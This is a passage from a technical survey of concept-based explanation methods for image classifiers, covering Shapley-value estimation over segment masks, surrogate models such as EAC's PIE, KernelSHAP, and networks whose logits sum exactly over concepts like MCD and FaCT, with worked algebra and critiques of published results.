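An error of 0.02 is small enough to find the masks that matter most, but it may be too large to rank dozens of minor ones. Minor masks matter more than they should in EAC because Sun and colleagues define an explanation as the subset of masks with the largest total score. Taken literally, that subset includes every mask with a score above zero, so a mask with no effect has a fair chance of being included through sampling noise. A few hundred orders would have been enough for the pictures they show, in which a single object stands out.

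They also report that the original network was still much slower after they "slightly" reduced the number of samples, and that it then scored much lower than the surrogates in tests. The lower scores are hard to explain. Halving the number of samples from 50,000 raises the error for the dog's head from 0.0019 to 0.0027, which could hardly change the order of any masks that matter, and the original network adds no error from imitation. Either the reduction was not slight or something else went wrong. They print no scores for the original network, so readers can't tell which.

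Other software uses far fewer runs. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a regression to the results for many coalitions. In DIANNA, a library of explanation methods, the documented default for images is 2,048 runs plus two per feature, or 2,088 for twenty regions. Hasić timed Monte Carlo Shapley values on the original ResNet-50 at 25 seconds per image with one superpixel algorithm and 36 seconds with another. These times are far shorter than the 24 hours Sun and colleagues reported, although Hasić does not state the number of samples and used superpixels rather than SAM masks. The 24-hour figure is therefore believable for one very compute-heavy setting, but it is weak evidence that concept masks need a surrogate.

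### Fewer runs, by ignoring some interactions

Unlike random sampling, three other methods use assumptions about which regions affect each other to decide which coalitions they can leave out.

CONE-SHAP, which Li and colleagues introduced two years before SAM, assumes that a superpixel interacts only with its neighbours. These are the superpixels that touch it and those clustered into the same concept, such as another wheel of the same jeep. The method draws five superpixels from this neighbourhood and tests all 32 combinations of them. It measures the logit instead of the probability and keeps everything outside the sampled group visible.

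This works for the dog because the head touches the body, so the method can hide both at once. It fails when the alternative evidence is far away and looks different. Suppose a husky on the left and a sled on the right are each enough for the class "dogsled". When CONE-SHAP hides parts of the husky, the sled stays visible and the logit hardly changes. The same happens when it hides parts of the sled, so both could score near zero.

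Li and colleagues prove that ignoring non-neighbours causes an expected error of at most 2ε if a measure of shared information is at most ε. The printed theorem applies this limit to the information a region shares with its neighbours, but the approximation ignores the non-neighbours, so the limit should presumably apply to them instead. Either way, the guarantee is useful only to someone who knows ε for the photograph.

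Their experiments give some idea of how much interactions matter. On 20 ImageNet classes, they removed the most important concepts from the images and measured the accuracy of an Inception-V3 classifier, where lower accuracy means a better choice of concepts. Removing one concept left 34.6% accuracy when they scored concepts by hiding each segment separately, and 34.2% with CONE-SHAP. Removing five left 8.4% and 4.7%. Hiding segments separately thus found the top concept about as well as CONE-SHAP but did worse on the lower-ranked ones. Monte Carlo Shapley values left 5.9% after five concepts, which is worse than CONE-SHAP even though CONE-SHAP is supposed to approximate them, so we can't use this test to judge how close CONE-SHAP gets to the true values.

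The choice of five neighbours also looks like a compromise to limit computation. In a trial on five classes, accuracy after removing the top concepts fell from 36.4% with four sampled neighbours to 32.4% with five. Li and colleagues stopped there and called five sufficient, though the results were still improving.

CorrSHAP (2025) assumes that regions interact if they look alike. *Superpixel Correlation for Explainable Image Classification* presents it as a way to consider only "interdependent" superpixels. According to Hasić's summary, the method converts each superpixel into a vector, subtracts the average and computes the cosine similarity of every pair. For each superpixel, it keeps the others whose similarity to it exceeds a threshold in absolute value, then runs the network on every combination of superpixels in that group.

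A serious weakness of CorrSHAP is that it groups masks by how similar they look, without using the network, so it can miss masks that interact in the network's prediction. Li and colleagues give the example of a guitar, whose strings matter to the prediction but can't distinguish it from a violin without the body. CorrSHAP may never test the strings and body together because they look nothing alike, but it may well test a brown dog with a brown sofa because their colors are similar.

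CorrSHAP is nevertheless about 55 times as fast as Monte Carlo Shapley values on ResNet-50, taking 0.46 seconds instead of 25, and its insertion and deletion scores stay within two points of theirs on all four networks that Hasić tested. Hasić also compares three versions of CorrSHAP. On ResNet-50, the slowest took six times as long as the fastest, but their insertion scores differed by 0.02 points. Interactions between superpixels may rarely matter in these photographs, which would support the assumption, or the tests may be too coarse to detect the interactions.

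A third approach, *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026), starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the lowest product of squared colour range, area and square root of perimeter. The merges form a binary tree with the whole photograph at the top. *ShapBPT* then works down the tree and computes Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to teams.

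Suppose the tree first divides a photograph into dog and background, then the dog into head and body and the background into snow and trees. An exact Shapley value for the head would test it with all eight combinations of body, snow and trees. The Owen value tests it with only four (nothing, the body, the whole background, and the body with the whole background) because it keeps snow and trees together. This assumes that distant branches of the tree affect a region only as blocks. If the network responded to a dog's head on snow but not among trees, the head's score could not reflect that difference.

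Each split needs two runs in every context where the region appears, and the next level down has four times as many cases to work through. The cost therefore grows roughly as 4ᵈ for a tree of depth d. That is still far below the cost of exact Shapley values, because a tree of depth d has 2ᵈ regions at the bottom. For sixteen regions, the methods with a fixed cost compare as follows:

| Method | What else is visible when it tests a region | Runs |
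|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | Every combination of the other regions | 65,536 |
| 500 random orders | Random combinations of the other regions | about 7,500 |
| CONE-SHAP | Combinations of a few neighbours, plus everything else | about 500 |
| ShapBPT, complete tree | Nearby branches separately, distant ones as blocks | 172 |
| ASE | Nothing, or all the other regions | 34 |

In practice, Rashid and colleagues build only part of the tree. They set a budget of 100, 500 or 1,000 runs and repeatedly split the region with the highest total score, which divides the image more finely where the network seems to respond. Like the second round of DSEG-LIME, this method can miss a region whose parts have opposite effects.

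Rashid and colleagues point out that SAM's overlapping masks don't fit into this scheme as they are, because Owen values need regions that nest neatly. They also criticise EAC for scoring SAM's initial masks once, with no way to divide a mask that is too coarse. They suggest that future work could paint the masks onto the photograph from largest to smallest, so that each pixel belongs to one region, and then merge neighbouring regions into a tree.

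Someone would still have to choose how to merge the regions. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) also uses Owen values, but groups regions by meaning, and argues that rectangular grids and standard superpixels often make poor hierarchies. A tree built by colour might merge a white dog's body with the snow, while a tree built by meaning would merge it with the dog's head. The two trees produce different coalitions, so the head can get two different scores from the same network and photograph.

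## Scoring masks on a surrogate, and what the algebra shows

EAC runs the target network on a sample of coalitions, fits a surrogate to the results, and estimates Shapley values on the surrogate. Seven years earlier, LIME used a simpler surrogate for image regions, with its fitted weights as the scores. The surrogate's mathematical form partly determines how far such scores can differ from the network's own, and that effect can be derived without experiments.

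### LIME's weighted line

LIME scores the superpixels of an image in four steps:

1. Draw how many superpixels to leave visible, then draw which ones, and grey out the rest. Repeat this to get many altered copies of the image.
2. Run the target network on each copy and record u(z), the probability of the class in question. Here z is a row with a 1 for each visible superpixel and a 0 for each hidden one.
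3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original image, π(z) = exp(−D²/s²). The kernel width s sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Find the sum g(z) = φ₀ + Σⱼ φⱼzⱼ that makes the total of π(z) · [u(z) − g(z)]² as small as possible.

The coefficient φⱼ is the score of superpixel j. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects K superpixels with the Lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits the sum using only those. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 for the photograph of the dog and guitar. They reported that explaining one prediction of the Inception network took about ten minutes.

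The kernel width can change the scores greatly. In the head-and-body example, the probability of "dog" is 0.95 for the full image, 0.90 when either part is hidden, and 0 when both are. With a very large s, all coalitions count about equally and each part scores 0.475, which is also its Shapley value. With a very small s, the coalition that hides both parts counts for almost nothing compared with those that hide one, and each part scores 0.05. Intermediate widths give scores in between, such as 0.3, that have no simple interpretation.

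No choice of s makes the weighted sum fit all the coalitions, because the head adds the same amount to the sum whether or not the body is visible. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a network may be too non-linear for any such sum to be faithful, even for images close to the original. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled copies and showing the result to the user.

### PIE step by step

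Sun and colleagues consider a linear surrogate too simple to imitate a modern network. Their scheme, PIE, works as follows:

1. Sample coalitions of the SAM masks. Run the target network on each one and record its probabilities for all classes, p₁, p₂ and so on.
2. Encode each coalition as a row z of ones and zeros.
3. Build a surrogate in two parts. The first is a map h that turns z into a feature vector of the same length as the network's own. The second is a copy of the network's final layer, followed by softmax.
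4. Train h so that the surrogate's probabilities, q₁, q₂ and so on, approach the network's. The training minimises the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, added up over the sampled coalitions. The weights of the final layer stay frozen.
5. Estimate the Shapley values by Monte Carlo sampling, using the surrogate's probability û(S) wherever the formula has u(S).

Sun and colleagues give two reasons for this design. First, it is fast: after step 1 the program no longer needs the network, and each further coalition takes only a little arithmetic. Second, PIE takes the last step from the network, so it has to learn only the relation between visible regions and features, whereas LIME has to learn the whole relation between visible regions and output. Sun and colleagues expect this to make the imitation more accurate.

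The name "per-input equivalence" is imprecise. Sun and colleagues argue that a simple model cannot match the network on every photograph but only has to be equivalent to it on one. Taken literally, this would allow a surrogate that ignored z and always returned the probabilities for the full photograph, and that surrogate would give every mask a score of zero. Shapley values depend on the output when masks are hidden, so the surrogate has to match the network on up to 2ⁿ altered versions of the photograph. Sun and colleagues say this takes "a few training samples", but they don't say how many or how they are drawn.

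### What a linear h can express

Sun and colleagues do not specify the form of h in their formula, though they call the fit a "simple linear neural network learning scheme". Zaval and Ozer (2024), in *Improving the Explain-Any-Concept by Introducing Nonlinearity to the Trainable Surrogate Model*, cite the released EAC code and report that h is a single trainable linear layer. Hasić also describes EAC's surrogate as linear.

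A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix A and adds a constant vector c, so h(z) = Az + c. With wᵢ and bᵢ for the frozen weights and constant of class i, and aⱼ for column j of A, the surrogate's logit for class i is

yᵢ = wᵢ · (Az + c) + bᵢ = (wᵢ · c + bᵢ) + Σⱼ (wᵢ · aⱼ) zⱼ

This is a constant plus a fixed amount for each visible mask, the same form as LIME's sum. The probabilities do not have this form, because softmax bends them. But the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, the log-odds, is simply the difference between two logits:

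log(pᵢ / pₖ) = yᵢ − yₖ

Revealing mask j therefore adds (wᵢ − wₖ) · aⱼ to the log-odds of class i over class k, regardless of which other masks are visible, so it multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

Real networks don't have to behave this way. Suppose snow multiplies the wolf-to-husky probability ratio by twenty when the animal is visible but doesn't change it when the animal is hidden. A linear PIE surrogate has to use one factor for both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one.

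The dog example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the network has only two classes, "dog" and "cat". The odds of "dog" are 9 to 1 with one part visible and 19 to 1 with both, so revealing the second part multiplies them by 19/9, or about 2.1. A surrogate that matches these values has to multiply the odds by the same factor when the first part is revealed. With neither part visible, the odds would then be 9 ÷ (19/9), or about 4.3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.81, whereas the network's is 0.

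With more classes, the constraint still applies to every pair, but the probability of a single class is less constrained. Revealing one part of the dog might raise "dog" a lot relative to "cat" but only slightly relative to "wolf", and together these effects can make the probability of "dog" jump to 0.90 and then level off. Sun and colleagues are therefore right that PIE can express things LIME's linear model cannot, but the extra flexibility comes from the softmax, which any surrogate can use as its final step.

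Reusing the network's final layer adds no flexibility at all. Softmax regression, a standard statistical model, also gives each class a logit that is a constant plus a fixed amount per mask. We can write its logits as y = Bz + a, where training can choose any matrix B and any vector a. PIE's logits are y = W(Az + c) + b, where the rows of W are the frozen class weights and b holds the frozen constants. Every PIE surrogate is therefore a softmax regression with B = WA and a = Wc + b. The reverse is also true if W has full row rank, meaning that no class's weights are a weighted sum of the other classes' weights. The matrix WWᵀ then has an inverse, and the choice

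A = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹B and c = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹(a − b)

reproduces any softmax regression exactly.

Full row rank requires at least as many features as classes. (A slightly weaker condition than full row rank is enough, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.) ResNet-50 has enough features for ImageNet, with 2,048 for 1,000 classes. ResNet-18 has only 512, so on ImageNet the frozen layer leaves PIE with fewer possible surrogates than softmax regression.

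If PIE does better than softmax regression on ResNet-50, the advantage must come from training. The frozen layer changes each step of gradient descent. In softmax regression, a step changes B by −ηG, where G is the gradient and η the learning rate. In PIE, it changes A by −ηWᵀG, and so changes B by −ηWWᵀG. The entries of WWᵀ are the dot products of the classes' weight vectors, so the coefficients for classes with similar weights, such as two breeds of terrier, tend to change together. This bias could help when there are few sampled coalitions or few training steps. Its effect fades with longer training, because every local minimum of softmax regression's cross-entropy is a global minimum. Given the same sufficiently varied coalitions and enough steps, both models would arrive at the same predictions.

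Sun and colleagues compare PIE with "a standard linear surrogate model" and attribute PIE's better scores to the linear surrogate over-simplifying the network. If that surrogate ended in a softmax, this explanation can't be right for ResNet-50, because the surrogate and PIE could express the same functions. If it predicted probabilities directly, as LIME does, the explanation may be right, but adding a softmax would have fixed the problem.

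Sun and colleagues also say that h extracts features "with the same semantics" as the network's. Training does not ensure this, because it compares only the probabilities. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, the feature vector can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit, so many different feature vectors produce the same output. Nothing in the training favours the network's own.

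If EAC explained the logit instead of the probability, the surrogate's linear form would make Monte Carlo sampling unnecessary. Mask j would always add wᵢ · aⱼ to the logit of class i, so that would also be its Shapley value, which is an average of its contributions. The program could calculate the scores directly from the trained surrogate.

### Adding a nonlinear layer

Zaval and Ozer doubt that one linear layer can stand in for a deep network's feature extractor. Their version, Enhanced EAC, puts an activation function and a second trainable layer into h:

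h(z) = A₂ · act(A₁z + c₁) + c₂

Here "act" applies a fixed function, such as tanh, sigmoid or ReLU, to each number separately. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The final layer is still frozen.

The log-odds between two classes no longer have to change by a fixed amount per mask. For example, a hidden unit that computes ReLU(animal + snow − 1) gives 1 when both masks are visible and 0 otherwise, so the surrogate can make snow matter only when the animal mask is also visible. With enough hidden units, such a surrogate can match any network on all 2ⁿ coalitions.

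The extra computation is small, at 255 seconds per ImageNet image in Zaval and Ozer's measurements, compared with 250 for the original. The need for more data may be a bigger problem. A linear h needs only enough varied coalitions to determine one effect per mask. A nonlinear h can fit the sampled coalitions closely and still be wrong about the others, because many functions can fit the same samples. Zaval and Ozer conclude from insertion and deletion scores that their surrogate approximates the network better, but they do not compare the two models' outputs on new coalitions.

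### A limit on the error

Kong and colleagues left the surrogate out of their ultrasound method because they expected it to make the explanation less faithful. A short proof limits how much harm a surrogate can do to the scores. Suppose its output differs from the network's by at most e on every coalition:

|û(S) − u(S)| ≤ e for every S

Each Shapley value averages changes of the form u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S). Replacing u with û puts an error of at most e into each of the two terms, so each change is wrong by at most 2e. An average of numbers that are each wrong by at most 2e is itself wrong by at most 2e. Hence

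|φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ| ≤ 2e

where φ̂ᵢ is the exact Shapley value on the surrogate. Monte Carlo sampling adds its own error on top. The limit can't be any lower in general: if the surrogate is too high by e whenever mask i is visible and too low by e whenever it is hidden, the score of mask i is too high by exactly 2e.

The ranking of masks is more reliable than this may suggest. The difference φᵢ − φⱼ is also an average, of u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S ∪ {j}) over coalitions S that contain neither mask. Its error is also at most 2e, so if two masks' scores on the surrogate differ by more than 2e, they are in the right order. With e = 0.05, a mask that scores 0.40 certainly belongs above one that scores 0.25. But if an image has twenty masks whose scores total 0.95, the average score is under 0.05, and an error bound of 0.10 guarantees almost nothing about the low-scoring masks.

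*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) studies the same problem for a wider family of methods. It measures the error as the length of the vector of score errors, and the corresponding factor for Shapley values is 2√n instead of 2. This agrees with the proof above, since n errors of 2e each make a vector of length 2e√n. The paper also shows that models that give the same predictions for all realistic photographs can still get very different scores when the method tests them on unrealistic ones. Photographs with grey or black holes are unrealistic, but PIE has an advantage here because it trains its surrogate on the same kind of masked image that it uses for scoring.

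Finding e would require running the network on every coalition, which would make the surrogate pointless. A more practical version of the limit replaces the maximum with averages. The error of φ̂ᵢ is at most the surrogate's average error on coalitions that include mask i plus its average error on those that leave it out, if the averages give every coalition size the same weight. A few hundred runs of the network on new coalitions would be enough to estimate both averages.

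### Correct scores from a surrogate that fits badly

A surrogate that matches the network closely gives nearly correct scores, but the head-and-body example proves that a surrogate can also give correct scores without a close match. The table compares the network with three surrogates. The least-squares line weights all four coalitions equally. The KernelSHAP line has to match the network on the blank and the full image. The softmax surrogate is what a linear PIE would converge to if the network had two classes and all four coalitions counted equally.

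| | Network | Least-squares line | KernelSHAP line | Softmax surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part visible | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.05 |
| One part visible | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.475 | 0.85 |
| Both parts visible | 0.95 | 1.16 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Loss from hiding one part | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.15 |
| Shapley value of each part | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |

All three surrogates give exactly the right Shapley values but mispredict the effect of hiding the head. Both linear surrogates predict that the probability falls by 0.475, when it actually falls by 0.05. The softmax surrogate is much closer to the network but still exaggerates the drop threefold. The least-squares surrogate also predicts a "probability" above 1 for the full image.

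This is bound to happen because twenty masks have only twenty scores but over a million coalitions, each with its own output, so many different functions share the same scores. Accurate Shapley values are therefore no evidence that a surrogate's individual predictions are accurate. To find the effect of hiding one region, it is better to hide it and run the network once.

### Why the weights matter

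The agreement in the last row of the table follows from how the line is fitted. When a program fits a line with equal weight on all 2ⁿ coalitions, the remaining errors add up to zero, both over all coalitions and over those that include mask i. (If they did not, changing the constant or the coefficient of mask i would improve the fit.) The errors therefore also add up to zero over the coalitions without mask i. This means that the line's average output equals the network's, both when mask i is visible and when it is hidden. For the line, the difference between the visible and hidden averages is the coefficient of mask i. For the network, the same difference is the average effect of revealing mask i when every coalition counts equally.

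This average is the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves this using derivatives and credits the result to Hammer and Holzman (1992). The Shapley value instead gives every coalition size equal weight. The two values are the same for two masks but usually differ for more. In the earlier example, the network outputs 1 when at least two of a dog's head, body and tail are visible, and each part has a Shapley value of ⅓. Adding the head changes the output for two of the four coalitions of the other parts, so its Banzhaf value is ½. The three Banzhaf values add up to 1.5, although the network's output never exceeds 1.

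A different set of weights makes the line return Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived the weights behind KernelSHAP. For a coalition of k out of n masks, the weight is

π(k) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. With twenty masks, a coalition of one mask weighs about 49,000 times as much as a coalition of ten. For the blank and the full image, the formula divides by zero, which amounts to an infinite weight. The program handles this by forcing the line to match the network on those two images. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fitted coefficients are then exactly the Shapley values, and that LIME's own weights do not generally have this property. A thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), restates their definitions and gives a fuller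 proof.

The weights are largest for nearly empty and nearly full images because a mask's own effect is easiest to separate from the rest in those images. The weights make the line's errors cancel in the averages that define the Shapley value, but they don't make the line a good imitation of the network, as the KernelSHAP column shows. They also don't correct for a misleading baseline fill. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that KernelSHAP is only as good as the outputs it is fitted to, so if grey patches distort the network's outputs, the scores will reflect that distortion.

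The same cancellation applies to PIE, though Sun and colleagues do not mention this. When a softmax regression reaches its lowest cross-entropy, the differences qᵢ − pᵢ for each class sum to zero over all coalitions and over those that include any given mask, which is the same condition as for the least-squares line. A linear PIE surrogate trained to convergence on all coalitions with equal weight would therefore have exactly the network's Banzhaf values for every class, provided that the final layer had full row rank. Its Shapley values, which EAC estimates, could still be wrong. By a similar argument, they would also be exact if PIE used KernelSHAP's weights in its training loss and matched the network exactly on the blank and full images. Changing the weights might therefore help EAC as much as changing h.

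All these results assume that the fit includes every coalition. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, examined fits that use only a sample of coalitions. The estimates approach the true Shapley values as the sample grows. In a test on census data with 250 repeated runs, nearly all of the error was random scatter rather than consistent bias. They also found that pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, which shows exactly the masks the first one hides, reduces the scatter with little extra computation.

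Step 1 of PIE samples coalitions and records the network's output for each, which is the data KernelSHAP needs. Fitting KernelSHAP's linear model to that data would estimate the network's Shapley values without training h or drawing 50,000 more samples. PIE is worth the extra work only if its surrogate predicts the unsampled coalitions well enough to give better estimates than KernelSHAP does from the same data. Sun and colleagues compare EAC with KernelSHAP, but they use SAM masks for EAC and superpixels for KernelSHAP, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the surrogate from the effect of the regions.

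### Training one explainer for many images

PIE trains a new surrogate for every photograph. FastSHAP (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) instead trains one explainer network on many photographs, which then scores all the regions of a new image in a single run. Training doesn't require true Shapley values, because the loss is KernelSHAP's weighted squared error, averaged over images and coalitions, and the scores that minimise it are the Shapley values. ViT-Shapley (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) applies the same approach to vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of square patches. TVE (2023) aims for an explainer that can transfer to other models.

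These methods move computation from each explanation to training, which helps when there are many thousands of images to explain. They also add a source of error. KernelSHAP fits its linear model's coefficients to runs on the image being explained, while a trained explainer predicts them from what it learned on other images and may do badly on an unusual one. FastSHAP and ViT-Shapley also evaluate image coalitions with a model trained to handle missing regions, so their scores may describe that model better than the original network.

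Concept masks don't fit easily into this approach, because the explainer returns scores for a fixed grid, while SAM's masks vary in number and shape between photographs. Adding up the scores of the patches inside a mask doesn't solve this, because the sum can differ from the mask's own Shapley value. Suppose a network outputs 1 whenever the head of one dog, the body of that dog, or a second dog is visible. If these are three separate regions, each has a Shapley value of ⅓, so the first dog's head and body add up to ⅔. If the first dog is a single mask, each dog gets ½.

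## Explanations that sum exactly to the network's output

LIME and EAC score regions using a surrogate model fitted to the network's outputs. Other methods work directly on the network's last step, which is simple enough to split arithmetically, and calculate how much each concept contributed to it. The contributions add up exactly to the logit, a property called completeness. An explanation can have this property and still be bad, for example if most of the sum comes from something that no concept covers.

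### Splitting the feature vector

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, developed the scoring that HU-MCD later adopted. It starts just before the final layer, where a network like ResNet-50 has one feature vector for each cell of a coarse grid over the image. The network averages these vectors into a single vector h and computes the logit w · h + b. MCD finds its concepts as follows:

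1. Collect the cell vectors from many images, either of one class or of all classes.
2. Write each vector as a mixture of as few of the others as possible, and put vectors that help to build one another into the same cluster.
3. In each cluster, find the few directions that account for most of the vectors. The subspace that these directions form is the concept.
4. Add a leftover subspace, which contains every direction at right angles to all the concepts.

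HU-MCD follows the same steps with one vector per SAM segment instead of one per grid cell.

The concepts and the leftover together span the whole feature space, so h splits into one part for each of n concepts and a leftover part h₀:

h = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ + h₀

Multiplying by the class weights w splits the logit in the same way:

w · h + b = w · h₁ + w · h₂ + … + w · hₙ + w · h₀ + b

Each product is one concept's contribution, which can be negative. The constant b belongs to no concept, so MCD reports it separately. The split is unique only if no direction in one concept is a linear combination of directions from the others. Vielhaben and colleagues assume only that no two concepts share a direction, which is slightly too weak to guarantee this. For example, three different lines through the origin of a plane share no direction, but a vector in that plane can be split among them in many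 ways.

Suppose a network has three features, and a photograph of a van gives h = (5, 2, 3). The weights for "van" are w = (1, 2, 1) and the constant is −2. The concept "wheel" has the direction (1, 0, 0), and "window" has (1, 1, 0). The leftover direction is then (0, 0, 1).

| Part | Share of the feature vector | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (3, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Window | (2, 2, 0) | 6 |
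| Leftover | (0, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Constant | none | −2 |
| Total | (5, 2, 3) | 10 |

Deleting the wheel part from the feature vector would lower the logit by exactly 3, but hiding the wheels in the photograph might not, because hiding them could change all three features.

The contributions also depend on which concepts are on the list, even for the same photograph and network. If the clustering had missed the windows, the wheel part would be (5, 0, 0) and the leftover (0, 2, 3). The wheels would then contribute 5 instead of 3, the leftover would contribute 7, and the total would still be 10.

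### How an exact sum can be a poor explanation

The sum is exact for any list of concepts, even random directions, because the leftover includes whatever they miss. An exact sum is therefore not evidence that the concepts are good. For example, a program that found no concepts would assign all 12 points to the leftover and still satisfy the equation.

MCD therefore also reports a completeness score for the whole class, based on how much of the weight vector w lies within the concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues show an example with a score of 0.66, so about a third of what the score measures is left over, belonging to no concept. The four largest concepts in that example score only 0.17, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.05. The score depends on the weights, not on any photograph, so the leftover's share of a particular logit may be much larger or smaller than a third. Even a leftover contribution of zero can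 mislead, because the leftover may contain one direction that adds 9 to the logit and another that subtracts 9.

Vielhaben and colleagues found that they needed far fewer concepts to reach a given completeness score when each concept could have several directions. This is partly automatic, because a concept with ten directions covers more of the feature space than a concept with one. A concept with more directions may also be harder to describe with a single word.

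A contribution to one logit doesn't show why the network preferred that class to another. If wheels add 3 to "police van" and 3 to "minibus", they make no difference to the choice between the two. Replacing w with the difference between the two classes' weights solves this, and the sum stays exact.

Exactness also requires that only linear operations follow the split. Averaging and the final layer are linear, but earlier layers are not. For example, applying ReLU to the sum 3 + 4 − 5 gives 2, but applying it to each number separately gives 3, 4 and 0, which add up to 7. Grobrügge and colleagues mention that future work could approximate the later layers with a linear model to score concepts in earlier ones. That linear model would be a surrogate, so its approximation errors would affect the scores.

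Even at the last layer, the equation does not show how the pixels produced the features. MCD shows where a concept appears by enlarging the feature grid to the size of the image, which treats each cell as describing only the patch beneath it. But Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProtoMask* that networks are now often so deep that a single cell responds to the entire image.

HU-MCD draws sharper regions, but its scores for an image no longer add up to that image's logit. It runs each segment through the network separately, with the rest of the image masked out, and splits the resulting vector into parts whose scores add up to the logit of that segment alone. Because the earlier layers are nonlinear, the segments' logits don't add up to the image's. For example, a van's wheels might score 4 and its body 9, while the whole van scores 10. To rank the concepts in an image,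 Grobrügge and colleagues assign each segment to its most active concept, drop the segments that best match the leftover, and average the scores of the rest. These steps are reasonable, but the scores used for the ranking are not guaranteed to add up to the image's logit.

### Networks that compute the prediction from concepts

Researchers can also build a network that has to produce the explanation to make its prediction, instead of splitting an existing one. In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) argue that explanations are trustworthy only if they directly construct the prediction. Their PiNets produce a coefficient for every pixel, multiply each pixel by its coefficient and add the results to get the logit.

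One of their experiments shows that this is not enough. They trained several PiNets to classify synthetic pictures of shapes. A naive version, which used only a simple layer to produce the coefficients, classified the pictures accurately, but its coefficients located the shapes hardly better than chance. The early layers had already computed the class, and the network could spread that result over the pixels in any pattern with the right total. Versions with a decoder designed to produce spatially coherent maps located the shapes much better. The sum was exact in both cases, so the improvement came from the restriction on the coefficients.

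Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, extend exact sums to earlier layers. They use B-cos networks, whose layers have no constants. For an input x, each unit computes

(ŵ · x) · |cos(ŵ, x)|ᴮ⁻¹

where ŵ is the unit's weight vector scaled to length 1, and cos is the cosine of the angle between ŵ and x. The number B determines how strongly the unit favours inputs that point the same way as its weights. For a given image the cosine is just a number, so the unit multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A stack of these layers does the same, which makes every logit an exact sum of contributions from any earlier layer.

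FaCT then inserts a sparse autoencoder between two layers. The autoencoder rewrites each location's feature vector as a mixture of a few learned directions, usually 16 or 32 out of 8,192 or 16,384. These directions are the concepts. The later layers receive only the rewritten vector, so anything the autoencoder fails to capture can't affect the prediction, and the explanation leaves no part of the output unexplained. A concept can also be a property such as colour rather than a region. In one example, an early-layer concept for yellow contributes 4.3% of the logit for "school bus", and no concept mask could show that colour separately from the bus.

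The contributions sum exactly to the output for the given image, but they don't measure how much the output would change if a concept were removed. For example, a unit with B = 2, weights (0.6, 0.8) and inputs (3, 4) has a cosine of 1 and an output of 5, with contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. If the first input drops to zero, the cosine falls to 0.8 and the output falls to 2.56, a loss of 2.44, although that input contributed only 1.8. In MCD's final layer, the loss and the contribution would be equal.

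Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that adding the autoencoder to a B-cos network lowers its ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%. This figure excludes any accuracy lost by choosing B-cos layers. The autoencoder adds little computation, with a DenseNet version taking at most 112 seconds to process 50,000 images instead of 104.

They tested the contributions by deleting concepts in order of claimed importance, on 8 images from each of 50 classes. The top logit and the accuracy both fell faster than under rankings of the same concepts by gradients or by Sobol indices, which estimate importance from many random deletions. The Sobol ranking was at a disadvantage because there were so many concepts that they used only 4 sampling rounds, compared with 32 in an earlier method. Even with 4 rounds, it took more than 32,000 runs per image.

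In the early layers, deleting just a few concepts made accuracy collapse. Those concepts were active in every image, and the researchers suspect that they encode an average feature vector. They contribute to every prediction, so they can't help a viewer understand a particular one. When the researchers repeated the test without deleting these concepts, accuracy no longer collapsed suddenly, and FaCT's ranking still performed best.

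FaCT uses the same concepts for all classes, which makes mistakes easier to study. For a basketball photograph that the network labelled "volleyball", concepts for the ball, jerseys and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits. Ranking concepts by their contribution to "volleyball" alone would have put these near the top, even though they do little to separate the two sports.

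### Classifying from SAM segments

SEG-MIL-CBM applies the same principle to concept masks. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, describe a model that classifies a photograph in five steps:

1. CLIP compares the photograph with a list of phrases and keeps the best matches.
2. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text, draws boxes for those phrases, and SAM turns each box into a mask.
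3. A network converts each masked segment into features, and a linear layer converts the features into concept scores. Training keeps these scores close to CLIP's own scores for the segment.
4. A linear classifier turns the concept scores of segment i into a class score gᵢ.
5. An attention module gives each segment a weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The logit is the sum of αᵢgᵢ over all segments.

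Each term αᵢgᵢ is a segment's contribution, and it splits further into contributions from individual concepts. As with FaCT, a segment's contribution differs from the effect of removing it. If a bird segment has a weight of 0.8 and a score of 10, and a water segment has a weight of 0.2 and a score of 5, the logit is 8 + 1 = 9. Without the bird segment, the water would get all the weight and the logit would be 5, a drop of only 4 even though the bird contributed 8. The picture shown to users normally omits two parts of the sum, the negative contributions, which are evidence against the class, and the classifier's constant.

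SEG-MIL-CBM is moderately less accurate than an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP features. The gap ranges from 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 to 3.9 points on Places365. On ImageNet, SEG-MIL-CBM scores 78.5%, compared with 80.2% for the linear classifier.

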